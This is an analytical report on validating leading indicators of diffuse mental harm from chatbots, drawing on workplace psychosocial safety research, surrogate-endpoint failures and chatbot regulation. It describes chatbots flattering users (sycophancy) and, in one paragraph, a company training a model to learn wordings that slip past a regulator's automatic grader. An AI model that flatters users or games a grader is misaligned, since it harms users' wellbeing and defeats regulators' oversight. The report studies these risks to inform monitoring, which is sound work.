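PSC has the best evidence of coming before the harm. *Predicting new major depression symptoms from long working hours, psychosocial safety climate* (Zadow, Dollard and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,084 full-time Australian employees who had no major depression symptoms at the start. A year later, 37 had developed them. The odds were about a third as high for workers with PSC scores above 37 as for the rest (odds ratio 0.32, interval 0.16 to 0.63). That is roughly 23 new cases among 383 workers with low scores and 14 among 701 with higher ones. About 94% of the low scorers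 stayed free of major symptoms, so the score predicts poorly which individuals will fall ill.

The evidence on prediction is weaker. Researchers had chosen the cut-off of 37 partly from the same data, which may exaggerate the result, as Zadow and colleagues acknowledge. They got similar results using the full range of scores. Workers with mild symptoms also stayed in the study, and they may have judged their managers more harshly. PSC had a correlation of −0.20 with later symptoms and −0.25 with symptoms at the start, while the two sets of symptoms had a correlation of 0.52. Removing the part that starting symptoms explain leaves:

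(−0.20 + 0.25 × 0.52) ÷ √((1 − 0.25²)(1 − 0.52²)) ≈ −0.08

As with job strain, this adjustment may also remove damage that bad management had already done.

Cho, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Association between psychosocial safety climate and depression risk among Korean workers*, describe a longer study by Dormann and colleagues of 1,905 Australian employees. Those with a poor psychosocial safety climate had more than twice the expected number of depression incidents over four years. But that figure came partly from simulations, and the data came from the same Australian survey project, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

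Most other studies can't even establish the order of events. Amoadu, Ansah and Sarfo (2023), in *Influence of psychosocial safety climate on occupational health and safety*, reviewed 93 studies and found that most had surveyed workers only once. Cho and colleagues also ran a single survey, giving the four-item version to 5,337 Korean employees. The odds of depression were 2.69 times as high in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group, but low mood may have led employees to rate their workplaces worse. The researchers couldn't average colleagues' answers because they didn't know who worked together.

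Two projects improve on this. Crispin, Afsharian and colleagues (2023), in *Psychosocial safety climate (PSC) and working conditions, predictors of mental health*, plan to link PSC surveys to records of antidepressant and opioid use, which don't depend on questionnaire answers. In Germany, *Establishing cut-off values on COPSOQ scales using depressive symptoms as criterion* compared workers' COPSOQ scores with their symptoms in a later survey. It defined depressive symptoms as a PHQ-9 score of 5 or more, half the usual cut-off, so its results mostly concern mild symptoms. Thresholds chosen this way still need to be tested on a new group of workers.

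The best evidence for the intervention test comes from 15 Dutch emergency departments. In eight of them, staff answered a short poll about their main problems, discussed the results as a team and then met the hospital's top managers. They repeated this cycle at least three times. *Reducing Psychosocial Risk Factors and Improving Employee Well-Being in Emergency Departments* (de Wijn and van der Doef, 2022) found that PSC rose in these eight departments and stayed the same in the other seven. Changes in workload, autonomy and emotional exhaustion did not differ significantly between the two groups.

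They suggest that the follow-up of about a year was too short. Another possible explanation is that the programme consisted of the communication and consultation that PSC items measure, so it could raise scores without reducing anyone's workload. The departments also chose whether to take part, which makes the comparison less reliable.

### When the indicator improves and people get worse

After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed those beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned patients whose extra beats had been suppressed by the drugs to receive either a drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that over about ten months, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo.

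Extra heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs killed people. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a similar case, in which a sepsis drug improved recovery from shock within 72 hours but increased deaths.

An indicator can predict harm without causing it. If a damaged heart causes both extra beats and sudden death, removing the beats won't repair the damage. A treatment that removes them can also do harm in some other way. Researchers call a marker that stands in for the real outcome a surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* cites the statisticians Fleming and DeMets's warning that correlation with an outcome is not enough to make a marker a surrogate. It observes that candidate surrogates often work for individual patients but fail when researchers compare treatments.

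A chatbot company could make the same mistake. Suppose late-night use predicts depression because depressed people can't sleep. If the company locked its app at midnight, late-night use would fall to zero, but depressed users would still be awake and would have one fewer thing to turn to.

The intervention test is the hardest because the experiment must measure both the indicator and the eventual harm, and a leading indicator is meant to avoid the wait for that harm. *Early Fungicidal Activity as a Candidate Surrogate Endpoint for All-Cause Mortality* sets out the steps that the US Institute of Medicine recommends for validating a marker. The marker must first track the outcome across patients. Trials must then show that treatment changes both the marker and the outcome, that the marker affects the outcome, and that the change in the marker accounts for the treatment's effect. The review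 found that treatments for a fungal infection around the brain affected how fast the fungus cleared, but it found no effect on deaths, so it couldn't complete the remaining steps.

The last step is difficult even in a randomised trial. Suppose a company makes its chatbot less flattering in such a trial, and researchers compare the users who then received less flattery with those who didn't. That comparison is no longer randomised, because a user's mood affects what they ask for and therefore how the chatbot replies. Wolfson and Henn (2014), in *Hard, harder, hardest*, explain that researchers would ideally know each person's marker both with and without the treatment, but they can observe only one of the two.

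Some surrogates, such as blood pressure, do pass these tests. According to *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993), lowering blood pressure reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a trial of a new blood pressure drug only has to show that it lowers blood pressure. Doctors trust this surrogate because earlier trials also measured heart attacks and strokes.

### What happens when people chase the score

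Rewards can make an indicator unreliable even if it passes the other tests. Companies can lower their recorded injury rates, for example, by discouraging reports. Berthelsen and colleagues mention a distinction between "espoused" PSC, what senior managers say in their policies, and "enacted" PSC, what lower-level managers do. If hospital executives' bonuses depended on PSC, they could publish a wellbeing policy and hold a consultation the week before the survey. Staff might then truthfully report better communication even though the wards were still short of nurses.

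None of the PSC studies above attached a reward to the score. Whether rewards would distort it matters in practice, because UniSA lists PSC as a minimum data requirement of the Public Sector Commission in Victoria, Australia. Researchers could compare PSC scores with something nobody is paid to improve, such as resignations, before and after PSC becomes a target. If scores jumped but resignations didn't change, the score probably became a less accurate measure of PSC.

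Chatbot companies could distort an indicator much faster than a hospital could. If a regulator penalised replies such as "I missed you", a company could use the regulator's automatic grader during training, so that the model generates thousands of wordings and learns the ones the grader misses. The chatbot might switch to "It's been quiet here without you", which would lower the measured rate without making the user any less attached.

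### Candidate indicators for chatbots

The next table applies the four tests to six possible chatbot indicators. "Tested" means researchers have run the test directly, whether or not the indicator passed. "Partly tested" means the evidence is indirect or uses a substitute for the harm.

| Indicator | Timing | Prediction | Intervention | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking responses | Partly tested | Untested | Tested | Untested |
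| Sycophancy | Partly tested | Untested | Partly tested | Untested |
| Long or late-night sessions | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Untested |
| Failed attempts to cut down | Partly tested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Reduced contact with people | Partly tested | Untested | Partly tested | Untested |
| Company practices, such as who can delay a release | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

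Relationship-seeking responses are the leading indicator with the best evidence because Kirk and colleagues varied them at random. Users became more attached, but their emotional health was no worse after four weeks. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. That trend is a reason to run a longer trial, but it isn't yet evidence of growing harm.

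To test the effects of sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Average satisfaction with real social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers had classed this measure as exploratory. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people, and the difference in satisfaction seems to have come from comparing those people with the chatbot. Participants with the neutral chatbot rated humans 0.56 points higher than the chatbot for making them feel understood, compared with 0.13 points for participants with the sycophantic one.

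Session time has been linked to both better and worse outcomes. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Those who used it on more days and for more minutes were functioning slightly better at week four, although usage explained only about 0.6% to 2.2% of the variation. People who felt it was helping may also have kept using it for that reason. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, by contrast, heavier users were lonelier. An alarm based on minutes alone could therefore flag both a useful therapy app and a harmful companion app. Blocking AI reduced loneliness in a two-week trial, but that doesn't show whether long or late sessions had caused it.

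A failed attempt to cut down is more specific, because it suggests a loss of control and not just heavy use. Researchers have included it in dependence scales, but the follow-up study of Chinese adolescents found that dependence, measured with a whole scale, didn't predict later anxiety or depression. The indicator would also be easy to game, since a company could reduce failed attempts by making it easier to stop or by persuading users that they have no reason to try.

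Reduced contact with people is closer to the harm than the chatbot's behaviour is, but it gives less warning, because someone who has stopped seeing friends has already lost something. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 chatbot users more than once and found that sustained use for companionship predicted less human interaction and, through it, lower wellbeing. People who used chatbots more intensively at first were more likely to still be using them at the follow-up, but using them for companionship did not clearly predict who continued. In the two-week trial, people who gave up AI also reported more contact with others, which fits the survey's finding about human interaction.

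Company practices are the nearest equivalent to PSC. A survey could ask a chatbot company's staff whether the safety team can delay a release, and whether it has ever done so. The second question helps show whether the team can use that power in practice. But there are few large chatbot companies. With only five to compare, the correlation between their survey scores and their users' later distress would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. Researchers would do better to follow many product teams over several releases.

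### Why user approval can point the wrong way

The table omits user approval because it can rise as the hazard gets worse. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the three chatbot styles, unlabeled, and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. A company that released the version users preferred would have picked the style that made people less satisfied with their social lives.

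Approval also depends on when a company asks for it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users at first found warm chatbots more engaging than cold ones, but most of that difference faded, and users did not rate the warm chatbots significantly more helpful. Ratings of a single conversation, which companies often use to train models, would therefore overstate how much people like such a chatbot after a month. Ratings of real conversations with Claude were also misleading, since users gave above-average approval to those that could distort their beliefs.

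Approval is still useful for finding rude or useless replies. But it could fail as a safety indicator in the same way the suppressed heartbeats did, with the score improving while users do worse.

### A study that would validate one indicator

Sycophancy would be a good indicator to validate because a company can measure it in every conversation and change it. Researchers could define a sycophancy score as the percentage of replies about personal conflicts in which the chatbot takes the user's side without question.

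For the first month, everyone uses the ordinary chatbot. The company logs the chatbot's replies, an automatic detector scores them with the same settings throughout, and people check a sample. At the start, users report how lonely and depressed they are. They also agree to let outside researchers link the scores to their later health.

The company then switches a randomly chosen half of them to a version that agrees less readily but is otherwise as similar as possible, including in warmth and memory. Ibrahim and colleagues kept tone and formatting the same across their chatbots for this reason, but in the steering trial, warmth and sycophancy changed together. Reducing sycophancy is easier to justify than increasing it because it doesn't expose anyone to more sycophancy than they would otherwise have encountered.

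Outside researchers who don't know which version each person has measure the outcomes at three and twelve months, including for people who stop using the chatbot. They use a loneliness questionnaire, phone records of calls to friends, a relative's account and, where possible, antidepressant prescriptions. A third group with no chatbot, like the word-game players in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, would show whether both versions did harm.

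The researchers would need about 4,000 people in each main group to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in loneliness at twelve months, if starting and final scores correlated at 0.6. If 30% dropped out, they would have to recruit about 5,700 per group.

The researchers would test prediction first, using only people who kept the ordinary version. They could choose a warning threshold using half of these people and check it on the other half, which avoids the problem with the PSC cut-off. Suppose that users who received 20 percentage points more sycophancy in the first month were 0.10 standard deviations lonelier a year later, after adjusting for their initial loneliness. This would show that sycophancy predicts loneliness, but not that it causes loneliness, because lonely people may also ask for more reassurance.

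The randomised comparison can separate the two explanations. If the new version cut sycophancy from 40% to 20% of replies and the whole association was causal, loneliness should be 0.10 standard deviations lower in the group using that version. Suppose the actual difference was 0.04, with an interval of about 0.005 to 0.075. Changing the chatbot would have reduced loneliness, but by less than expected from the first month's scores. The table shows how to interpret other results.

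| Sycophancy | Loneliness after a year | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | Fell | The indicator passes for this kind of change |
| Fell | No clear change | It may only be a sign of loneliness, or the effect is too small to detect |
| Fell | Rose | The change did harm, as the heart drugs did |
| Hardly changed | Fell | The new version helped in some other way |

The three-month results would show whether contact with friends had started to change before loneliness did. If three-month results reliably predicted twelve-month results in several trials, later trials could stop after three months.

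One successful trial wouldn't be enough to establish sycophancy as a leading indicator of loneliness, because a company can reduce sycophancy in many ways, and each might affect people differently. It could retrain the model, add a standing instruction or let users choose a blunter style. Researchers would need several trials to see whether larger cuts in sycophancy consistently led to larger falls in loneliness.

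The incentive test would come last. A regulator could reward companies for low scores on a published set of test messages and keep a second set secret. If a chatbot's score fell from 40% to 20% on the published messages but only to 35% on the secret ones, three quarters of the improvement would not have carried over. The regulator could then replace the published messages and repeat the loneliness study with the retrained chatbot to check whether scores were still related to loneliness as they were in the original trial.

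## Duties to measure and act in workplaces and for chatbots

A well-validated indicator prevents harm only if someone is required to measure it and act on a bad score. In workplaces, this responsibility falls to employers, who have a legal duty to protect a known group of people and may have to show an inspector what they have done. Governments have begun to give chatbot companies similar duties, but the rules mostly concern severe harm or the companies' own procedures, so slight harm to many users could continue without anyone having to report it.

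### The employer's duty

The international standard ISO 45003, published in 2021, gives employers guidance on psychosocial risks from the organisation of work, social factors such as bullying, and the working environment. It describes three levels of action: changing how the organisation works, training staff to cope, and rehabilitating people already harmed. The standard is voluntary, but a safety consultant told INTHEBLACK, an Australian accountants' magazine, that it can help employers understand their legal obligations.

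In Australia, those obligations are binding. The Australian Government's *Managing Psychosocial Hazards at Work Code of Practice 2024* (2024) explains that federal safety law requires employers to eliminate psychosocial risks so far as is "reasonably practicable", and otherwise minimise them. Employers must consider how likely and severe the harm is and what could prevent it before they consider the cost. They can reject a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, but must then look for a cheaper one. An employer can't give its staff less protection because it is short of money.

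Under these rules, the call handlers in the earlier example could elect a health and safety representative, whom their employer would have to consult. The employer could not replace the agreed form of consultation with a survey unless the workers accepted the change. This matters because the handlers' complaint about abusive callers came up in discussion, not in the questionnaire. If the employer did nothing, an inspector could cite the code in a notice ordering improvements.

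The state of Victoria's own regulations came into force on 1 December 2025. VGSO's *VPS employer guide* (2025), from the state government's lawyers, explains that an employer can rely on training alone only if changing the work, its management or its setting isn't reasonably practicable. If the employer combines training with other measures, training must not be the main one. So a resilience course alone would not be enough for the call handlers if their employer could reasonably change the rota. Employers must also review their measures before changing a system of work, after a report of psychological injury, or when a health and safety representative asks.

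Victoria dropped a plan to make employers with more than 50 staff report complaints of bullying, sexual harassment and aggression to the regulator every six months. Even under these strict rules, employers measure hazards mainly to fix them, and the regulator gets no regular count of complaints.

### Japan's Stress Check

*The Stress Check Program* (Kawakami and Tsutsumi, 2016) describes a Japanese law that requires every workplace with 50 or more employees to offer a stress survey at least once a year. Japan's parliament voted in 2025 to extend the duty to smaller workplaces by 2028.

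*The differences of the economic losses due to presenteeism and treatment costs* lists the programme's three parts. Workers take the survey and see their own results, those with high stress can ask for an interview with a doctor, and the employer analyses the results by group to improve working conditions. The law requires employers to offer the first two but only to make an effort at the third, so an employer can comply by surveying its staff every year without changing their working conditions.

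Japan is a good place to test whether surveying workers about stress helps by itself. In *Effect of the National Stress Check Program on mental health among workers*, Imamura, Asai and colleagues (2018) surveyed workers as the programme began and again a year later. They compared workers who reported only taking the stress survey, only an improvement in working conditions, both, or neither. Psychological distress fell significantly more in the group reporting both than in the group reporting neither, but the difference was small. Taking the survey without any improvement at work had no clear effect.

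This weakly supports the idea that employers have to act on the results. Few people reported both, and they were not randomly assigned to that group. Workers who felt better for some other reason may also have been more likely to report improved conditions.

Changing the work doesn't reliably improve mental health either. *Workplace interventions focusing on how to plan, organize and design the work*, a review of hospital studies, includes a randomised trial of 434 people in Japan. Staff identified good working practices and adopted them. After six months they had more support from colleagues and more realistic goals, but their mental health had not changed.

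Tsutsumi, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Implementation and effectiveness of the Stress Check Program* that, five years after it began, the programme still needed more evaluation. Japan's national institute for occupational safety also considered the evidence limited, so Izawa, Kubo and colleagues, in *A study on the assessment of stress and prevention of mental health*, followed 20,000 workers for two years to see whether self-care and workplace improvements were linked to better mental health. There is no good reason yet to think that measuring distress reduces it, so a law that only required chatbot companies to publish distress figures might not help users.

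### California's chatbot laws

SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Eichen and Leong think this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots (*Adam's Law*, 2026).

From July 2027, companies must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. They must describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts and state how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. The act requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, points out that it gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Companies don't have to report the results of those measurements.

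A count of referrals is nearly impossible to interpret. If 10,000 conversations a year ought to lead to a referral and a company's detector catches 60% of them, the count is 6,000. Improving the detector to catch 90% would raise the count to 9,000, but so would keeping the same detector while the chatbot drove the number of such conversations up to 15,000. The office can't even calculate a rate, because the act limits the report to the items it lists and the number of users isn't one of them.

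An earlier version of the bill would have provided more information. According to a 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, it would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject first. The second figure would have measured a hazard. That version also required regular independent audits.

SB 1119, or Adam's Law, brought back audits in September 2026 and protects users under 18. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI supported it. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only American law that requires both risk assessments and independent child safety audits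 for such chatbots.

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is much closer to workplace law. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including excessive flattery, claiming to have emotions and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. By default, children can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day.

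The law therefore limits both hazards and exposure, but companies don't have to publish how often their chatbots flatter children or how many children reach the time limit. Companies must assess psychological harm only if it is "severe and reasonably foreseeable", which would exclude a slight rise in loneliness. Chatbots already on the market don't need their first audit until 2029, and companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including many makers of companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

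### European and Chinese rules

The EU AI Act bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit a vulnerability such as their age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble includes harm that accumulates over time, which could cover gradual dependence. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess systemic risks, which can include effects on public health, and report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health. A company could use the risk assessment to look for diffuse harm, but the act doesn't specify how to measure it. Incident reports would miss diffuse harm because they are filed only after a serious incident.

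The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year whether their services have serious negative effects on mental wellbeing. They must also undergo a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data on such risks. These duties apply once the European Commission has designated the platform or search engine.

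It is less clear how far this act applies to chatbots. It defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't do. A chatbot's search function could still count as a search engine, though. The act also lets each company it covers choose how to measure wellbeing, so two companies' results might not be comparable.

Five Chinese government bodies issued rules specifically for human-like chatbots in April 2026, effective 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. It lists emotional dependency and psychological harm among the risks that prompted the rules. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) on the December 2025 draft described it as a significant expansion of China's AI regulation, which had focused on controlling content.

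The draft required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. Large services also had to cover user numbers, time spent and the detection of high-risk users in a security assessment. These requirements would give the authorities data on exposure and some outcomes, which SB 243 does not. The final measures may differ on these points.

| Rule | Hazards | Exposure | Outcomes | Company's own actions |
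|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Not reported | Not reported | Measured for suicidal thoughts, but not reported | Number of crisis referrals, protocols |
| Adam's Law | Limits on 14 behaviours | Default time limits | Severe harm to children, in risk assessments | Audits of compliance |
| EU AI Act | Ban on harmful manipulation | No specific measure | Serious incidents | Steps to reduce systemic risks |
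| Digital Services Act | Service design, in risk assessments | No specific measure | Serious effects on mental wellbeing | Yearly audits |
| China's 2025 draft | Design requirements | User numbers and time spent | Emotions and dependence | Interventions |

### Voluntary use and its benefits

Workplace duties are based on the assumption that staff can't easily avoid a hazard. A call handler who dislikes the rota may have to accept it because they need the income, but most people can close a chatbot whenever they like, and many find it useful. Some people have less choice because their employer expects them to use one. Adam's Law excludes chatbots that companies provide only to their own staff, but ordinary workplace duties could apply to those.

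Jobs are also mostly good for people, and safety law doesn't require employers to prove it. It only requires them to remove hazards they can reasonably avoid. A chatbot company could have the same duty. It would then have to compare versions of its product rather than defend chatbots in general.

The workplace analogy is weaker when users want the hazard. Few workers would ask for less control over their breaks, but most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic chatbot. A regulator could reasonably require a less flattering default, because people can't weigh a harm that is too slight to notice. One could also argue that adults should be free to choose sycophancy, so the regulator could require a clear explanation of the alternative and let them switch to it.

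### A hazard that varies by user and version

Call handlers on a team share one rota, so the team's average score describes a condition they all work under. Two people using the same version of a chatbot may have very different experiences, which an average would hide, and both may be using a new version next month. Companies could show the variation between users by reporting how a hazard is distributed, for example the share of users whose chatbot sided with them in most conversations about personal conflicts.

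They could deal with the second by reporting each version separately. Suppose a company offers a plain model that flatters users in 5% of replies and a warm one that does so in 20%. If 80% of replies come from the plain model, the overall rate is 8%. A year later, the company has cut the rates to 4% and 18%, but half of all replies now come from the warm model, so the overall rate is 11%. Users receive more flattery even though both models have improved. A regulator would need the separate rates to judge the models and the overall rate to judge users' exposure.

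Victoria requires employers to review their measures before changing a system of work. Adam's Law similarly requires a new risk assessment before a "substantial modification", which it defines as an update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. A company might argue that a change of tone doesn't qualify, although the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic was roughly that kind of change. A safer rule would require the company to run the same short set of tests on every update, and to do a full assessment if the scores moved by more than a fixed amount.

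### Users without representatives

In Australia, workers can elect a health and safety representative, who can raise a complaint without naming the worker who made it. Chatbot users have no elected representative. They can press the thumbs-down button, but the company has no duty to consult them about what to change.

Adam's Law makes a small start. By 2028, companies must test whether samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features, but they don't have to ask those families what else about the chatbot worries them. The law also requires companies to give outsiders a way to report incidents, and the state's attorney general to run a separate complaints system.

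A standing user panel would be closer to a workplace representative. An independent body could select users at random, pay them for their time, show them the hazard rates for each version of the chatbot and let them demand a review. The panel should include former users.

Random selection would probably miss rare experiences. If one user in 1,000 were severely dependent, a random panel of 200 would have an 18% chance of including at least one such user, so the organisers would need to recruit some heavy users deliberately. Those users might well defend the features that keep them attached, but they could also warn a company against removing a feature overnight, as Replika did.

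### Access to the company's data

Employers, like chatbot companies, keep a lot of data private, but call handlers know their own rota and can compare it with their colleagues'. A chatbot user sees only their own conversations, so they can't tell whether the chatbot flatters everyone.

Under Adam's Law, an independent auditor can see all the documents needed for the audit. The company chooses the auditor but may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and does not check whether children are lonelier. The attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report for cause, while the public gets only a high-level summary. The law gives outside researchers no access to data.

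Regulators could strengthen such audits by choosing the auditor and having the auditor test the company's classifiers on real conversations. An auditor who checked 1,000 randomly chosen flags could estimate the share that were correct to within about three percentage points. Researchers who want to link chatbot use to later health need more than an audit, and the Digital Services Act's system of approved access is a possible model. Anthropic's pilot with outside universities showed that a company can answer researchers' questions without handing over the conversations, but Anthropic took part voluntarily.

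### Calls for independent monitoring

Health researchers increasingly want such access to be compulsory. In *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) argue that current policies don't provide a coordinated response to the psychological risks of general-purpose chatbots. They want companies to test for sycophancy before release, and governments to require independent monitoring afterwards, modelled on how medicines are monitored. This would include tracking incidents, studying how people behave in ordinary use and disclosing harms publicly. They also call for large, independent long-term studies, which matter most for diffuse harm.

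*A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the World Health Organization published recommendations from a workshop of more than 30 specialists. The specialists wanted governments and companies to treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, even when the product isn't meant for mental health, and to track long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. At a research conference in October, a campaigner from the Future of Life Institute went further and declared a "public health emergency". The evidence doesn't yet show an emergency across the population, but it doesn't rule out a small average harm either. The case for monitoring doesn't depend on an emergency, since only better data would settle the question.

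### When monitoring is itself a hazard

Monitoring people's mental states can also harm them. Australia's federal code lists "intrusive surveillance" as a psychosocial hazard, alongside bullying and excessive workloads. The EU AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data. Tobey and colleagues describe a bill California's legislature passed in 2026 to stop employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer emotions, except for safety. It would be odd to restrict this monitoring at work but require companies to assess people's moods whenever they ask a chatbot for advice.

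The Stress Check is a partial answer, because employers can't see an individual's results without that person's consent. But a worker who wants the doctor's interview has to request it through the employer, which reveals that they are highly stressed, so some workers will prefer to go without help. Chatbot regulators should avoid this weakness.

A company can measure diffuse harm without assessing every user's state of mind. It can use the chatbot's replies to measure hazards and study outcomes in a sample of volunteers. The sycophancy trial outlined earlier would need to recruit about 11,400 people for its two main groups, or roughly one in every 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Those people could agree to questionnaires and links to their health records, and could later withdraw.

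Crisis detection is harder to reconcile with privacy, because a company can't offer a helpline to someone in danger without checking what they wrote. It could run that check during the conversation and then discard the result. Adam's Law instead requires companies to keep certain conversations that show a child's risk of self-harm, for example when they have notified a parent, for at least three years. Those records could help a family or a court find out what went wrong, but some teenagers who know about them will stop confiding in the chatbot.
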